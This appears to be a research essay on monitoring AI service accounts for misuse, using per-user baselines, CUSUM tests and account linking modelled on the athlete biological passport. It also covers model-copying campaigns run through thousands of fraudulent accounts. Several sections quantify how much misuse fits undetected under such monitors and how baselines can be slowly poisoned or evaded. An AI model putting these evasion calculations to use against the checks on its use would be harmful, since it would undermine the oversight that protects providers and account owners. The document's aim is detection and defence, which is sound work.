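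The online-game test in *You Are Not My Teammate* compares an account's last 5 matches with a baseline of the 20 before them, and this baseline can absorb misuse. If someone else takes over the account, after 5 matches the recent set comes entirely from the new player and the baseline entirely from the old one. After 15 matches, half the baseline comes from the new player, and after 25 all of it does, so the change is no longer visible. The researchers had told participants which habits to change, so a real takeover might look different.

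No study published in 2026 or earlier seems to test a per-user baseline on AI traffic with known cases of misuse. One reason is limited access to data. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) explains that measuring how common split tasks are would require private logs, which its researchers didn't have. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), which adds up risk within a single conversation, estimates false alarms from public chats because customer logs weren't available.

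The existing benchmarks can't properly test personal baselines, because their simulated users have no individual habits. In the 2025 benchmark, every honest user's requests come from the same pool, so honest users hardly differ from one another and a personal limit would be no tighter than a common one. The harmful users mix in harmful requests from the start, which leaves no earlier, honest period for comparison. A passport would do badly on this benchmark even if it worked well on real accounts.

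An AI company could use its own logs to compare a personal limit with a monitor that accumulates suspicion. It could take accounts with several months of ordinary use and add the recorded traffic of confirmed key thefts to some of them. Both methods should raise the same number of flags per week, so that neither looks better just because it flags more people. Key thefts are a good place to start because the owner's earlier traffic is usually legitimate. To measure adaptation, the company could then show one group of testers their scores and withhold them from another, a comparison the trials in sport have not yet made.

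## How much misuse fits under a personal limit, and which tests reduce it

Until a company runs such a comparison, the best way to estimate how much misuse a personal limit lets through is to calculate it for an invented account. We use the earlier account, whose weekly misuse score, the percentage of its requests that look suspicious, averages 6 with a spread of 2. For simplicity, suppose at first that the service knows this average exactly. The 99.9% limit is then 6 + 3.09 × 2, or about 12.2, slightly lower than the earlier 12.6, which allowed for an uncertain average. If the account makes 500 requests a week, each point of the score represents five requests.

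### A small excess every week

Suppose a user makes ten extra suspicious requests a week, which adds 2 points to each week's score. The account now averages 8, well below the limit, and the chance of a flag in any one week is 1.8%. The chance of at least one flag over 20 weeks is 31%. By then the user has made about 200 extra suspicious requests, and probably nobody has noticed. In trials, the passport missed small doses of EPO for the same reason.

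Weekly limits are poor at detecting steady misuse because they test each week separately. Averaging over many weeks partly cancels random variation but preserves the effect of steady misuse. The average of 20 honest weeks has a spread of 2/√20, or 0.45, so a single test on that average can use a limit of 7.4 and still flag only 0.1% of honest users. An account whose true average is 8 exceeds this limit 92% of the time. The single test also flags fewer honest users than 20 weekly tests at 99.9%, which would give each honest user a 2% chance of a false flag.

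A test on the average of five weeks, the longest series in WADA's rules, would catch this misuse only about 20% of the time. But a 20-week average reacts slowly. If the misuse began in week 16, it would raise that average by only half a point, and the test would catch it about 2% of the time.

### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) test doesn't require the service to guess when misuse began. Each week, the service subtracts 7 from the score and adds the result to a running total. The 7 is halfway between the honest average of 6 and the average of 8 that the service wants to detect. The service resets the total to zero if it falls below zero, and raises a flag if it passes about 10.

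For example, weekly scores of 9, 6, 10, 7, 8, 11 and 9 give running totals of 2, 1, 4, 4, 5, 9 and 11. The test flags the account in the seventh week, although none of its scores exceeded the weekly limit of 12.2. In honest use, the total loses a point a week on average, so it keeps returning to zero.

The statistician Page invented the method, and Moustakides later proved that it has the shortest worst-case average delay for a given rate of false alarms, as Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, explain. The proof assumes that the service knows the size of the shift it is looking for. For a marker that a service watches continuously, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give exact formulas:

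average time between false alarms = 2(eʰ − h − 1)/μ²

average time to detect the shift = 2(e⁻ʰ + h − 1)/μ²

Here μ is the size of the shift, measured in weekly spreads, and h is the alarm threshold on the formulas' own scale. In the example μ is 1, because the shift of 2 points equals the spread. The formulas are a good approximation for weekly scores, and the 2026 paper proves that they become exact for separate readings as the shift gets smaller. The table uses the formulas to compare CUSUM with a weekly limit that has the same false alarm rate.

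| Average time between false alarms for one account | Average time to detect 2 extra points a week: weekly limit | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 weeks | 55 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 10,000 weeks | 305 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 100,000 weeks | about 1,800 weeks | 20 weeks |

The first row corresponds to the 99.9% limit. In the service with 100 million accounts, moving from the first row to the last would cut false flags from about 100,000 a week to about 1,000. This hundredfold reduction only doubles CUSUM's delay, whereas the weekly limit would take about 35 years to catch the same misuse. This is a strong reason to use a cumulative test where misuse is rare and false flags are the main problem.

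CUSUM takes longer to detect shifts much smaller than the one it is set up for. The version above would take almost three years on average to detect an extra half a point a week, though the weekly limit would take more than eight years. A service could run a second CUSUM for smaller shifts, but this would produce more false flags.

### Why the undetected total grows only with the square root of time

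A cumulative test can't remove all undetected misuse, but it restricts how quickly the total can grow. Let S be the weekly spread and n the number of weeks. If the weeks are independent, their variances add up, so the sum of n honest scores has a variance of nS² and a spread of S√n. Misuse that adds E points in total raises the sum by E. At a specificity of 99.9%, the test flags a sum more than 3.09 × S√n above its usual level. To have at most an even chance of a flag, the user must therefore keep to

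E ≤ c × S × √n, with c = 3.09

For a user who will accept only a 10% chance of a flag, c is 1.81. In both cases, quadrupling the number of weeks only doubles the total misuse a user can fit under the limit, so the average amount per week falls as the number of weeks grows.

The next table compares this test with weekly limits. Both have a 0.1% chance of a false flag over the whole period and a 50% chance of flagging a user who is misusing the system.

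| Weeks | Total excess, weekly limits only | Total excess, test on the sum | Excess per week, test on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 20 | 12 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 83 | 28 | 1.4 |
| 52 | 197 | 45 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 361 | 62 | 0.6 |

Over a year, the test on the sum reduces the allowance from nearly 1,000 suspicious requests to about 220. But each account has its own allowance, so a person with ten accounts has ten allowances unless the service can link the accounts.

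Taking readings more often doesn't reduce the total misuse that fits under the limit. Switching from weekly to daily scores would make n seven times larger, but the year's requests would be the same and their sum would vary just as much. A steadier marker does reduce the total, because halving S halves the allowance.

The same square-root law limits other kinds of hidden activity. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves it for secret radio messages. A sender who hides a signal in background noise can send a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of the channel. If the number grows faster than that, either the observer eventually detects the signal or the receiver can't read the message reliably. The paper compares this with steganography, which hides messages in files such as images, and where a similar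 law limits how many symbols the sender can safely change.

*Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations* (Anumula, Yardi and Ravi, 2026) offers a closer parallel to a stolen key. In its model, a server is supposed to run only one customer's jobs, but its operator secretly runs other people's too. The customer sees how many jobs the server completed in each busy period, which is a stretch without a pause. Here too, the number of extra jobs the operator can hide grows with the square root of the number of busy periods.

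Under their formula, the hidden share of jobs shrinks as the number of busy periods grows. Suppose the customer's own jobs keep the server busy half the time, and the operator wants the false-alarm and miss rates of the customer's best test to add up to at least 78%, where guessing gives 100%. Over 10,000 busy periods, the operator can hide about 110 jobs among the customer's 20,000. Over a million busy periods, the customer's jobs increase a hundredfold to two million, but the hidden ones increase only tenfold to about 1,100. Anumula and colleagues also found that the law holds if the customer sees only how long each busy period lasted, although they argue that job counts are at least as good for detection.

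All these results assume the observer has a fixed number of readings, but a real service monitors continuously, and a user may know how often its test raises false alarms. Ramtin and colleagues studied an adversary who knows this rate and chooses the size of the shift accordingly. They measured damage as the size of the shift multiplied by the average time to detection, and found that the largest possible damage grows with the square root of the time between false alarms.

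For the invented account, with one false alarm per 1,000 weeks, their formulas show that a user could accumulate at most about 49 points on average before CUSUM flagged the account, compared with about 230 under the weekly limit. If the service wanted a tenth as many false alarms, the maximum for CUSUM would be about three times higher. These totals are much less alarming than they sound, since even 49 points would take more than four years to accumulate. The calculation does favour the service by assuming that CUSUM is set up for the exact shift the user chose.

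### When the service isn't sure what is normal

The square-root law also assumes that the observer knows what normal looks like. According to *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017), a sender can keep sending hidden information at a constant rate when the observer is unsure of the background noise. *Bounds on Covert Capacity with Sub-Exponential Random Slot Selection* (2024) notes that the law fails when the observer is uncertain.

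A service has to estimate each account's average. If it has only ten honest weeks of history, the estimate has a spread of about 0.6. The test on the next 20 weeks then needs a limit of about 8.4 instead of 7.4, and it catches the extra 2 points only 31% of the time, down from 92%. With a full year of honest history, it catches them 76% of the time.

Waiting longer doesn't solve this problem, because averaging more later weeks doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the first ten. An excess of nearly 2 points a week would have an even chance of going undetected however long the test lasted, so the undetected total would again grow in proportion to time. A longer history of honest use can therefore help more than a longer test.

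The test can also flag honest users whose work changes. If a new project raises an honest user's average by 1 point, the original 20-week test has a 20% chance of flagging the account. If the project raises the average by 2 points, the chance is 92%, the same as for misuse that causes an equal increase.

Such flags could be common, judging by the blood data that Berthelot and colleagues analysed. Their test for lasting shifts flagged cyclists who had moved from amateur to professional status especially often. For the blood protein IGF-1, it flagged 71% of them, compared with 25% of those who stayed amateurs and 42% of those who were professionals throughout. A test for single outlying readings flagged only 7% of the cyclists who changed status. Longer records may explain part of the difference, since they make a shift easier to detect. A new training programme is also an obvious innocent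 cause.

Anyone who reviews a cumulative flag therefore needs to see roughly when the shift began, because an honest user may be able to explain what changed then.

### Baselines that rise with the user

Honest use changes, so a service can't keep the baseline at 6 forever. But an updating baseline can also adjust to misuse, a problem known as baseline drift. Suppose the service updates the baseline each week by giving the new score a weight of 0.1 and the old baseline a weight of 0.9, and the user's average rises by 0.1 points a week. The baseline rises too, but more slowly at first. Each update closes a tenth of the gap between the user's average and the baseline, so the gap levels off at 1 point, where a tenth of it equals the weekly rise.

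After a year, the user's average has risen by 5.2 points to 11.2, and the baseline has reached about 10.2. The limit has risen from 12.3 to 16.5. It starts slightly above 12.2 because a moving baseline is less certain than a known average. The chance of a flag in any one week never exceeds about 0.5%, and the chance of any flag during the year is roughly 20%, compared with 5% for an honest account. The year's excess adds up to 138 points, about three times what the test on the sum would allow if the service knew the original average.

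With a faster rise of 0.2 points a week, the gap settles at 2 points and the user's chance of being flagged during the year increases to about half.

The service could detect the drift by comparing an account's most recent ten weeks with a fixed baseline, its average over 20 weeks from before the rise. At a specificity of 99.9%, this comparison flags a difference of more than 2.4 points. The rising account would have an even chance of being flagged by about week 28 and would almost certainly be flagged by the end of the year.

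A fixed reference becomes outdated. An honest user whose average has permanently risen by 3 points has a 78% chance of being flagged under the same test. Once a reviewer has cleared the account, the service can choose a new reference period. It shouldn't do this automatically every few months, because the reference would then drift too, only in larger steps.

Giving all past weeks equal weight is a simpler remedy. If the rising account began with ten weeks of honest use, an average of its whole history would lag about 3 points behind by the end of the year. The chance of a flag in the year's final week would rise from 0.5% to about 6%. But the baseline would take years to adjust to an honest change in use.

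### Earlier research on slow poisoning

Researchers studied this problem earlier in computer networks. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested a detector that learned a research network's normal traffic and looked for attempts to overload the network. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. After an attacker gradually distorted the training data over three weeks, it missed about 50%.

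The attack worked by making normal traffic look more variable, much as an erratic history widens a personal limit. *Antidote* (2009), a follow-up by the same group, tested three kinds of poisoning and developed a defence. Later work found that a detector built on more robust statistics, which extreme values affect less, resisted poisoning much better.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can move a baseline that is an average of past readings. They measured the movement in multiples of the distance from the baseline to the limit. If the baseline starts with n readings and the attacker adds i more, the result depends on what the detector keeps:

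| Baseline | Largest movement |
|---|---|
| Average of all readings so far | ln(1 + i/n) |
| Average with a fixed window of n readings | i/n |
| Fixed window, attacker supplies a share ν of the readings | ν/(1 − ν) on average, however long the attack lasts |

If a detector starts with ten readings, an attacker needs at least 191 more to move the baseline by three times the distance to the limit when the detector keeps every reading, but only 30 when it uses a fixed window. Both figures are for the worst case, in which the attacker knows the baseline and places every reading exactly on the limit. A user whose score varies by 2 points from week to week could not control it so precisely. In tests with real web traffic and 20 kinds of attack, the baseline still moved steadily, at about half the speed given by the fixed-window formula.

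The last row of the table is the most encouraging, but it applies only to accounts where honest users supply most of the readings. An attacker who supplies 5% of the readings can move the baseline by only about 5% of the distance to the limit. A thief who adds a few requests to a busy company's traffic is similarly limited, provided the service builds its baseline from individual requests. When the account's owner is the misuser, all the readings come from that person, and there is no honest traffic to hold the baseline in place.

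More recent detectors may be harder to mislead. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can’t Boil This Frog*, examined neural networks that detect attacks on industrial control systems and keep learning from new data. Gradual poisoning was still possible but harder than researchers had reported in other fields. But an AI user's requests are probably much easier to change without arousing suspicion than the behaviour of industrial machinery, which follows physical laws and fixed routines.

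### Misuse from the first week

A fixed reference is useless if the reference period contains misuse, and the adaptive model's starting values protect against this only briefly. In the method Roshan and colleagues describe, only a person's first two readings are judged against the population range alone. In the worked example, two weeks averaging 20 raise a new account's limit from 23.8 to 26.3.

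A population ceiling is a maximum that no personal limit may exceed. The new-account limit of 23.8 is a natural choice, because a history of high scores then never gives an account a higher limit than a new account has. For the account that averages 20, this ceiling raises the chance of a flag from 0.1% to 2.8% a week, and from 5% to about 77% over a year.

The ceiling causes more false flags for honest users with high scores. If honest accounts' averages vary around 10 with a spread of 4, as in the earlier example, the ceiling tightens the limit for about 2.8% of them. An honest account that averages 20 has the same 77% chance of a flag within a year as the misuser. The security firm that averages 30 would get a flag nearly every week. After checking such customers, the service should raise their ceiling rather than remove it, in case somebody steals the account.

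A ceiling can't detect moderate misuse that began when the account did. An account that has always averaged 15 has a personal limit of about 21 and never gets near the ceiling. Cumulative tests hardly help, because honest accounts differ so much from one another. Testing a new account's 20-week average against the population would lower the limit only from 23.8 to 22.4. Averaging can't show whether 15 is high for this user if the service has no record of the user's honest behavior.

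The service could also be stricter with newcomers. Lowering the first week's specificity from 99.9% to 99% would reduce the limit to 20.4, and an account averaging 20 would have a 42% chance of being flagged that week instead of 2.8%. But 1% of honest newcomers would also be flagged in their first week, ten times as many as before. This may be acceptable if a flag leads only to a temporary restriction on risky tasks.

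### Hidden limits, random checks and other remedies

Keeping limits secret makes it harder to stay just below them. A user who knew the weekly limit and could control the score might hold it at 12 every week, which would add 312 points in a year without being flagged. A user who doesn't know the limit has to leave a margin or risk exceeding it.

However, secrecy is a weak defence on its own. Kloft and Laskov argue that a security system shouldn't depend on keeping its workings secret, and they assume that the attacker knows the baseline at every stage. Warnings and blocked tasks also reveal roughly where the limit is. Secrecy also hurts honest customers, who can't tell in advance whether a new project will cause trouble. The CUSUM depends less on secrecy. It would flag the user who stayed at 12 in the third week, because each week adds 5 to the running total.

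An AI service can use a classifier to score every request, so it doesn't need to choose a day for the test as doping officers do. But a thorough examination, in which a stronger model reads all of an account's recent requests together, may be too expensive to run on everybody. If the service instead examined a random 2% of accounts each week, a user who misused it for 20 weeks would have a 33% chance of being examined at least once, even if their weekly score never changed.

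With 100 million accounts, that would mean two million examinations a week. If 1 account in 10,000 is misusing the service, only about 200 of those examinations would involve misusers. It might be better to use the same effort to examine accounts more often as their running totals rise, while leaving every account some chance of being examined.

Using fixed calendar weeks also makes misuse harder to detect when it spans two of them. A burst of misuse that adds 8 points to one week's score has an 82% chance of being flagged. If the burst falls across two weeks and adds 4 points to each, the chance drops to about 26%. The service could instead calculate the score every day for the previous seven days, so that some period always contains the whole burst. Each person would then be tested more often, so each test would need a stricter threshold to limit false flags.

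Measuring several markers can help as much as measuring for longer, but only if misuse changes them and they vary independently. Suppose a service adds three markers together, after putting them on the same scale, and flags 0.1% of honest weeks:

| Markers in the sum | Chance of a flag in one week of misuse |
|---|---|
| One, raised by one spread | 1.8% |
| Three independent markers, all raised by one spread | 8.7% |
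| Three markers with correlations of 0.8, all raised by one spread | 2.2% |
| Three independent markers, only one raised | 0.6% |

Adding markers that the misuse doesn't affect makes detection worse, because they contribute only random variation. More markers also mean more ways for a legitimate change in use to cause a flag. For example, a move from chat to an automated agent could raise volume, repetition and tool use at once.

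Leaving flagged scores out of the baseline does almost nothing against the slow rise described above, because fewer than 1 week in 200 is flagged. It can even help an attacker who is poisoning the baseline of a stolen account. Kloft and Laskov point out that once the attacker has moved the baseline far enough, honest readings start to fall outside the limit. If the detector leaves those out, the attacker's share of the remaining readings grows and the baseline moves faster.

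Their remedy is to pause updating and return to an earlier, safe baseline when too many honest readings are flagged. On an AI service, reviewers would have to establish which readings were honest. If a user's honest use had really changed, the pause would also prolong the false flags until somebody cleared the account.

A cumulative test against a fixed reference, combined with a population ceiling, seems the best of these remedies to try first. Both need only stored scores and simple arithmetic, and both still work when users know how they operate. How well they work depends mainly on how often honest users' averages change, which a company could measure in its own logs before acting on any flags.

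### When a single request does the harm

These tests suit misuse that is harmful in bulk, such as spam, fraud or copying a model. A spammer who can send only 200 messages a year through an account has little reason to use it. The tests are less useful against a user who wants one dangerous answer about a weapon, because that may take only one request.

One more suspicious request among 500 adds 0.2 points to the week's score and raises the chance of a flag from 0.10% to 0.14%. It adds 0.01 points to a 20-week average, so averaging makes it even harder to detect. Lowering the limit enough to catch one extra request, for instance to 6.2, would flag 46% of honest weeks.

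The square-root law doesn't help either, because it already allows about 31 suspicious requests in the first week. A CUSUM that takes ten weeks to flag misuse can limit a long fraud campaign, but it can't undo an answer the model has already given.

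## Keeping one baseline to one person

The amount of misuse a person can fit under a personal limit grows only with the square root of time, but this restricts them only if all their activity counts towards the same baseline. In sport that is nearly guaranteed, because an athlete has one body and can't start a new baseline after a bad test. Testers also check the athlete's identity each time, draw the blood themselves, and watch the athlete give urine.

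### Swapped and reused urine

Even so, some athletes have swapped their urine samples. The passport can often detect another person's urine because steroid profiles differ between people and are fairly stable within each person. Athletes who submit their own clean urine, collected before they started doping, are much harder to catch because the sample fits their baseline. After the 2014 Paralympics in Sochi, investigators found signs of tampering on a sample bottle from the Russian skier and biathlete Nikolay Polukhin. DNA testing showed that the urine was his own. He lost a gold medal and two silvers.

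*Detection of sample swapping in anti-doping investigations using machine learning* (Rahman, Piper and colleagues, March 2026) describes an automatic search for reused samples. The researchers trained a neural network to compare two steroid profiles, each consisting of six concentrations and five ratios, and estimate whether both came from the same urine. They had 67,651 profiles from one laboratory and used 55,153 of them for training. Confirmed cases of reuse are too rare to train on, so the researchers created artificial matches by changing each value in a profile by up to 15%, roughly the uncertainty of a laboratory measurement. They created non-matches by pairing profiles from different athletes.

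They then tested the network on about 550 samples that the laboratory had analysed twice. It recognised 98% of the repeats from men, with a specificity of 100%, and 97% of those from women, with a specificity of 99%.

Detecting reused urine in practice is harder than this test, because it requires comparing samples from the same athlete, and two genuine samples from an athlete whose values are steady may look very similar. Each non-matching pair in the study came from two different athletes, so the study doesn't show how often the network would mistake two such samples for one. Searching a whole archive would also produce many false matches. At a specificity of 99%, comparing one woman's sample with 20,000 others would give about 200. A match is therefore only a reason for further analysis, and Rahman and colleagues suggest comparing the salts in the two samples.

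Unlike a personal limit, which flags readings too far from the athlete's past ones, this network flags readings that are too close to them. An AI service could compare accounts in the same way, because two accounts that behave almost identically may have the same owner.

### Accounts that don't match one person

On an AI service, one person can open a hundred accounts, a hundred people can share one, and an account can be sold or stolen. A person who uses many accounts leaves only a small part of the evidence in each baseline. A shared account's baseline doesn't describe any one of its users. If 900 people used an account equally, a single misuser would make about 0.1% of its requests and be almost undetectable. Of these three cases, a personal baseline works well only when an account passes to someone else, as in the stolen-key case.

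*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to AI services for use by other programs. Of the 1,588 separate routes to a service in these projects, 19.1% could choose or rotate between accounts. These figures count software, so they don't measure how many people use several accounts or how much traffic they send.

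Having a second account isn't always against the rules. Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could read, 48 restrict account sharing, but only 35 restrict using several accounts or repeatedly claiming free allowances. Many honest people also keep one account for work and another for home.

Stolen access is easy to find. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) analysed data that criminals stole from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. The data included dozens of working API keys and thousands of valid session tokens (which keep a user logged in) for large technology and AI companies. Resellers offer access to AI models for 70–90% less than the normal subscription price, and one had nearly 900 active users.

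### Networks of copying accounts

The largest known account networks belong to campaigns that copy a model's outputs to train a rival. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account over the full campaigns. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

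In September, Anthropic reported a much larger campaign, which it attributed to Alibaba. It counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When the company banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

The number of exchanges per account varied enormously between the campaigns in the September report:

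| Company accused | Accounts | Exchanges | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 273 | over 3 million in 10 days | about 1,100 |
| Alibaba | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million on the busiest day | about 860 |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 in 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | almost 300,000 in 10 days | about 6 |

Hardly anyone types 860 requests a day, though a business's software might easily send that many. Six or 13 a day would be unremarkable for almost any account. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's requests were real questions from its own customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's model. Most of these accounts would therefore not have stood out individually by volume or content.

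Anthropic made all these attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. It based them on internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own services. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. The account totals are also uncertain, because they include only the accounts Anthropic managed to link. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes an earlier letter in which Anthropic put Alibaba's campaign at 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the totals can't be added together.

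Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment on the June accusation when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In July, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce rejected US accusations of copying more generally in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said they lacked "any actual evidence" and reflected a double standard, because many US companies had trained on the outputs of Chinese models. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry also called a US government advisory on the subject groundless in September.

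Chinese officials had been somewhat more open in July talks with US officials in Chengdu, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They defended training on another model's outputs as a standard technique, but said they were willing to act if it amounted to intellectual property theft. The technique is common and legal, but that wouldn't justify opening thousands of accounts under false identities. The ministry didn't address that accusation in its July statement.

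### How much linking reduces hidden misuse

We can calculate the benefit of linking accounts using the invented account whose weekly misuse score has a spread of 2. By the square-root rule, its user can add about 30 extra points in total over 25 weeks with an even chance of being flagged.

Someone with 100 such accounts can hide 30 points in each, or 3,000 in total. If the service knows that the accounts belong to the same person, it can add their scores and run one test. Honest variation partly cancels across accounts, so the spread of the total is only √100, or 10, times that of one account. The person can then hide about 300 points, or 3 per account.

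| Accounts | Hidden in 25 weeks, tested separately | Hidden in 25 weeks, tested as one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 300 | 95 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 3,500 | 105,000 | about 1,800 |

The service gets this benefit only if it finds nearly all the accounts. If it links 90 of the 100, the person can hide about 285 points in those 90 and another 300 in the 10 it missed. If it links only half, the person can hide about 1,700 points in total.

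The calculation also assumes that honest scores in different accounts vary independently. A model release can raise many accounts' scores in the same week, and even a correlation of 0.1 between the accounts would increase the hidden total from 300 to about 990. Subtracting the average change across the service would remove some of this shared variation. More fundamentally, accounts opened for copying have no honest history, so the service doesn't know what their normal total should be.

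A service doesn't need to link everyone's accounts in advance. Someone who hides 30 points in each of 100 accounts will have about 50 of them flagged. If staff can find the whole network from any one flag, that person has to keep every account below its limit to stay undetected. For an even chance of avoiding all flags, they can add only about 6 points per account, or 630 in total. Looking for links only after a flag gives most of the benefit of linking everyone in advance, without investigating the connections of millions of people who have done nothing unusual.

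Research on monitors that keep a user's history likewise finds that they are of limited use when a service can't link accounts.

### Evidence that accounts belong together

Some networks leave obvious traces. Kirk describes an AI video company with free trials that received over 105,000 automated sign-up attempts in a month from only 251 internet addresses. In the DeepSeek campaign, Anthropic found shared payment methods, coordinated timing and identical traffic patterns. It had more trouble with Moonshot, which used several types of account.

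On a large service, one clue is rarely enough to link two accounts to the same person. Suppose that among 100 million accounts, one other account belongs to a particular user. A network clue that matches 1 in 10,000 unrelated accounts would match about 10,000 wrong accounts along with the right one. Adding a second, independent clue of the same strength, such as the timing of requests, would leave about one wrong account, and adding a third would almost certainly leave no wrong accounts.

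The clues often aren't independent. Colleagues in an office may share a network, a company card, working hours and prompt templates, so these clues would all match for the same innocent reason. A clue that ordinary colleagues seldom share, such as disposable email addresses from the same unusual provider, would be stronger evidence than another sign that they work together.

Similar behaviour is probably the most useful clue when payment details and addresses differ, since a copying campaign needs many requests of the same kind. Its weakness, as with the search for reused urine, is the huge number of comparisons. A service with 100 million accounts has about 5 million billion possible pairs. Even if only one unrelated pair in a billion matched by chance, the service would have about 5 million false links.

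Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. This makes sense when new accounts are easy to get, as the switch to a second pool shows. It also means a mistake can affect thousands of accounts at once.

### Identity checks

An identity check makes it harder for one person to open many accounts. Anthropic can require a check when it sees signs of resold access or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Users may have to provide a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. Someone who wanted 3,500 verified accounts would need convincing forgeries or about 3,500 people willing to submit their own documents and selfies.

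But the check shows only who verified the account, not who uses it a month later. Doping officers avoid this problem by checking the athlete's identity at every test. An AI service can't ask for a selfie with every request, and Kirk explains that a thief with a stolen session token doesn't need to log in at all. A verified owner can also rent out the account. Identity checks therefore work best with a personal baseline, which can show that someone else is probably using the account and that another check is due.

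A verified business customer may have thousands of employees and several API keys. A separate baseline for each key would be more informative than one for the whole company, as long as the service can still combine them.

### Limits and costs for new accounts

Stricter limits for new accounts make replacing banned ones less useful. If new accounts could send only 100 requests a day, someone who wanted 3 million exchanges a day would need 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500. The cap wouldn't affect a network that sends 13 requests a day from each account, and it would annoy a start-up that launched its product in its account's first week. The service could lift the cap early for customers whose business it has checked. Anthropic already uses a narrower restriction, which stops new API accounts from editing conversations in certain ways that copiers often use.

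If the cap ended after a month, a banned network would need a month to return to full speed. The cap wouldn't delay someone who had already prepared a second pool, as seems to have happened in the Alibaba campaign.

A fee for opening an account has little effect on large-scale copying. Suppose the service charges a $20 deposit and keeps the money if it bans the account. An account that makes 860 exchanges a day for 30 days makes 25,800 in total, so the deposit adds less than a tenth of a cent to each. At Xiaomi's rate of about 270 exchanges per account in 20 days, the deposit would add about 7 cents to each. A deposit is therefore much more effective if other limits already force a copier to spread requests over many accounts. It also has little effect on anyone who pays with a stolen card, because the cost falls on the cardholder.

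Free credits reward people for opening accounts, which is the opposite of what a deposit does. Kirk found that some resellers build their business on such offers, which range from $100 in bonus credits to $350,000 for AI start-ups. Checking applicants before granting the larger credits would affect few ordinary users and remove much of the incentive.

Kirk also recommends passkeys, which replace passwords with a login tied to the user's device and are hard to create in bulk or share. Okta, the company Kirk works for, has seen no passkeys in the sign-up fraud it tracks. This is weak evidence for passkeys, because fraudsters have no reason to use them while most services accept something easier, and because Okta sells login security.

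### Costs to honest users

All these measures require a service to know more about its users. Linking uses payment details, internet addresses and records of behaviour, and an identity check can connect a person's name with very private conversations. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification*, an outside company called Persona holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic looks at them only when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic also says it doesn't use them to train its models. Keeping them at Persona limits the number of copies, but a leak there would still expose people's documents.

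A service can reduce the risk by asking for documents only after a flag or before especially risky tasks. It can also compare coded versions of card numbers without showing reviewers the numbers, and delete unused links after a few months. These steps don't fully answer the objection, because a dissident who needs anonymity may reasonably decide not to use a service that might ask for a passport later.

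Investigating networks of accounts also exposes people who never chose to share data with the provider. In traffic it attributed to Chinese companies, Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of users of other AI services. Reviewers can establish that accounts are passing on other people's requests by reading a small sample, so they should read only that and remove names where possible.

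Identity checks exclude people who can't provide the right document. Anthropic doesn't accept student cards or employee badges, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company can't make exceptions. Anthropic allows several attempts and says that a better photo or a different government document solves most failures, but this doesn't help someone who has no such document. The fairest compromise is probably to let unverified users keep ordinary access, with stricter limits on volume and on dangerous tasks, even though they would get worse service without having been found to do anything wrong.

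Wrongly linking accounts can be more damaging than an ordinary false flag because an innocent person inherits someone else's record. Suppose a group of 100 linked accounts exceeds its combined limit, but five of them belong to innocent people who use the same network. The test shows only that the total is unusual, not which accounts caused it. The service should therefore use links to decide which accounts to review together, and ban an account only if there is also evidence from that account. A user who appeals needs to know that the decision relied on a supposed connection with other accounts, since an honest user may be able to explain a shared card or address.

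This rule would let some copying accounts survive, because an account that sends six ordinary-looking requests a day may never provide enough evidence on its own. The service could slow down the combined traffic from these accounts or require an identity check instead of banning them. An honest user could pass the check and continue, while someone running thousands of accounts would find it much harder to pass for all of them.

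Both the thief and the service's response can harm the owner of a stolen account. Kirk describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for use they had not authorised, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. A ban would also take away the owner's access to the service. In the stolen-key case, it would have punished the companies that the criminals stole from. The service can instead cancel the key, end all open sessions and ask the owner to create new credentials. Kirk also recommends capping spending and accepting a key only from known internet addresses, which limit the damage even if nobody notices the theft.

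A thief's account network can include both stolen and fake accounts, and a personal baseline can help tell them apart. An account with two years of ordinary use and a sudden change last week was probably stolen, while one that behaved like the rest of the network from its first day is probably fake. Once the owner regains control of a stolen account, the service should remove the thief's readings and restore the old baseline, so the owner's normal use doesn't cause another flag.
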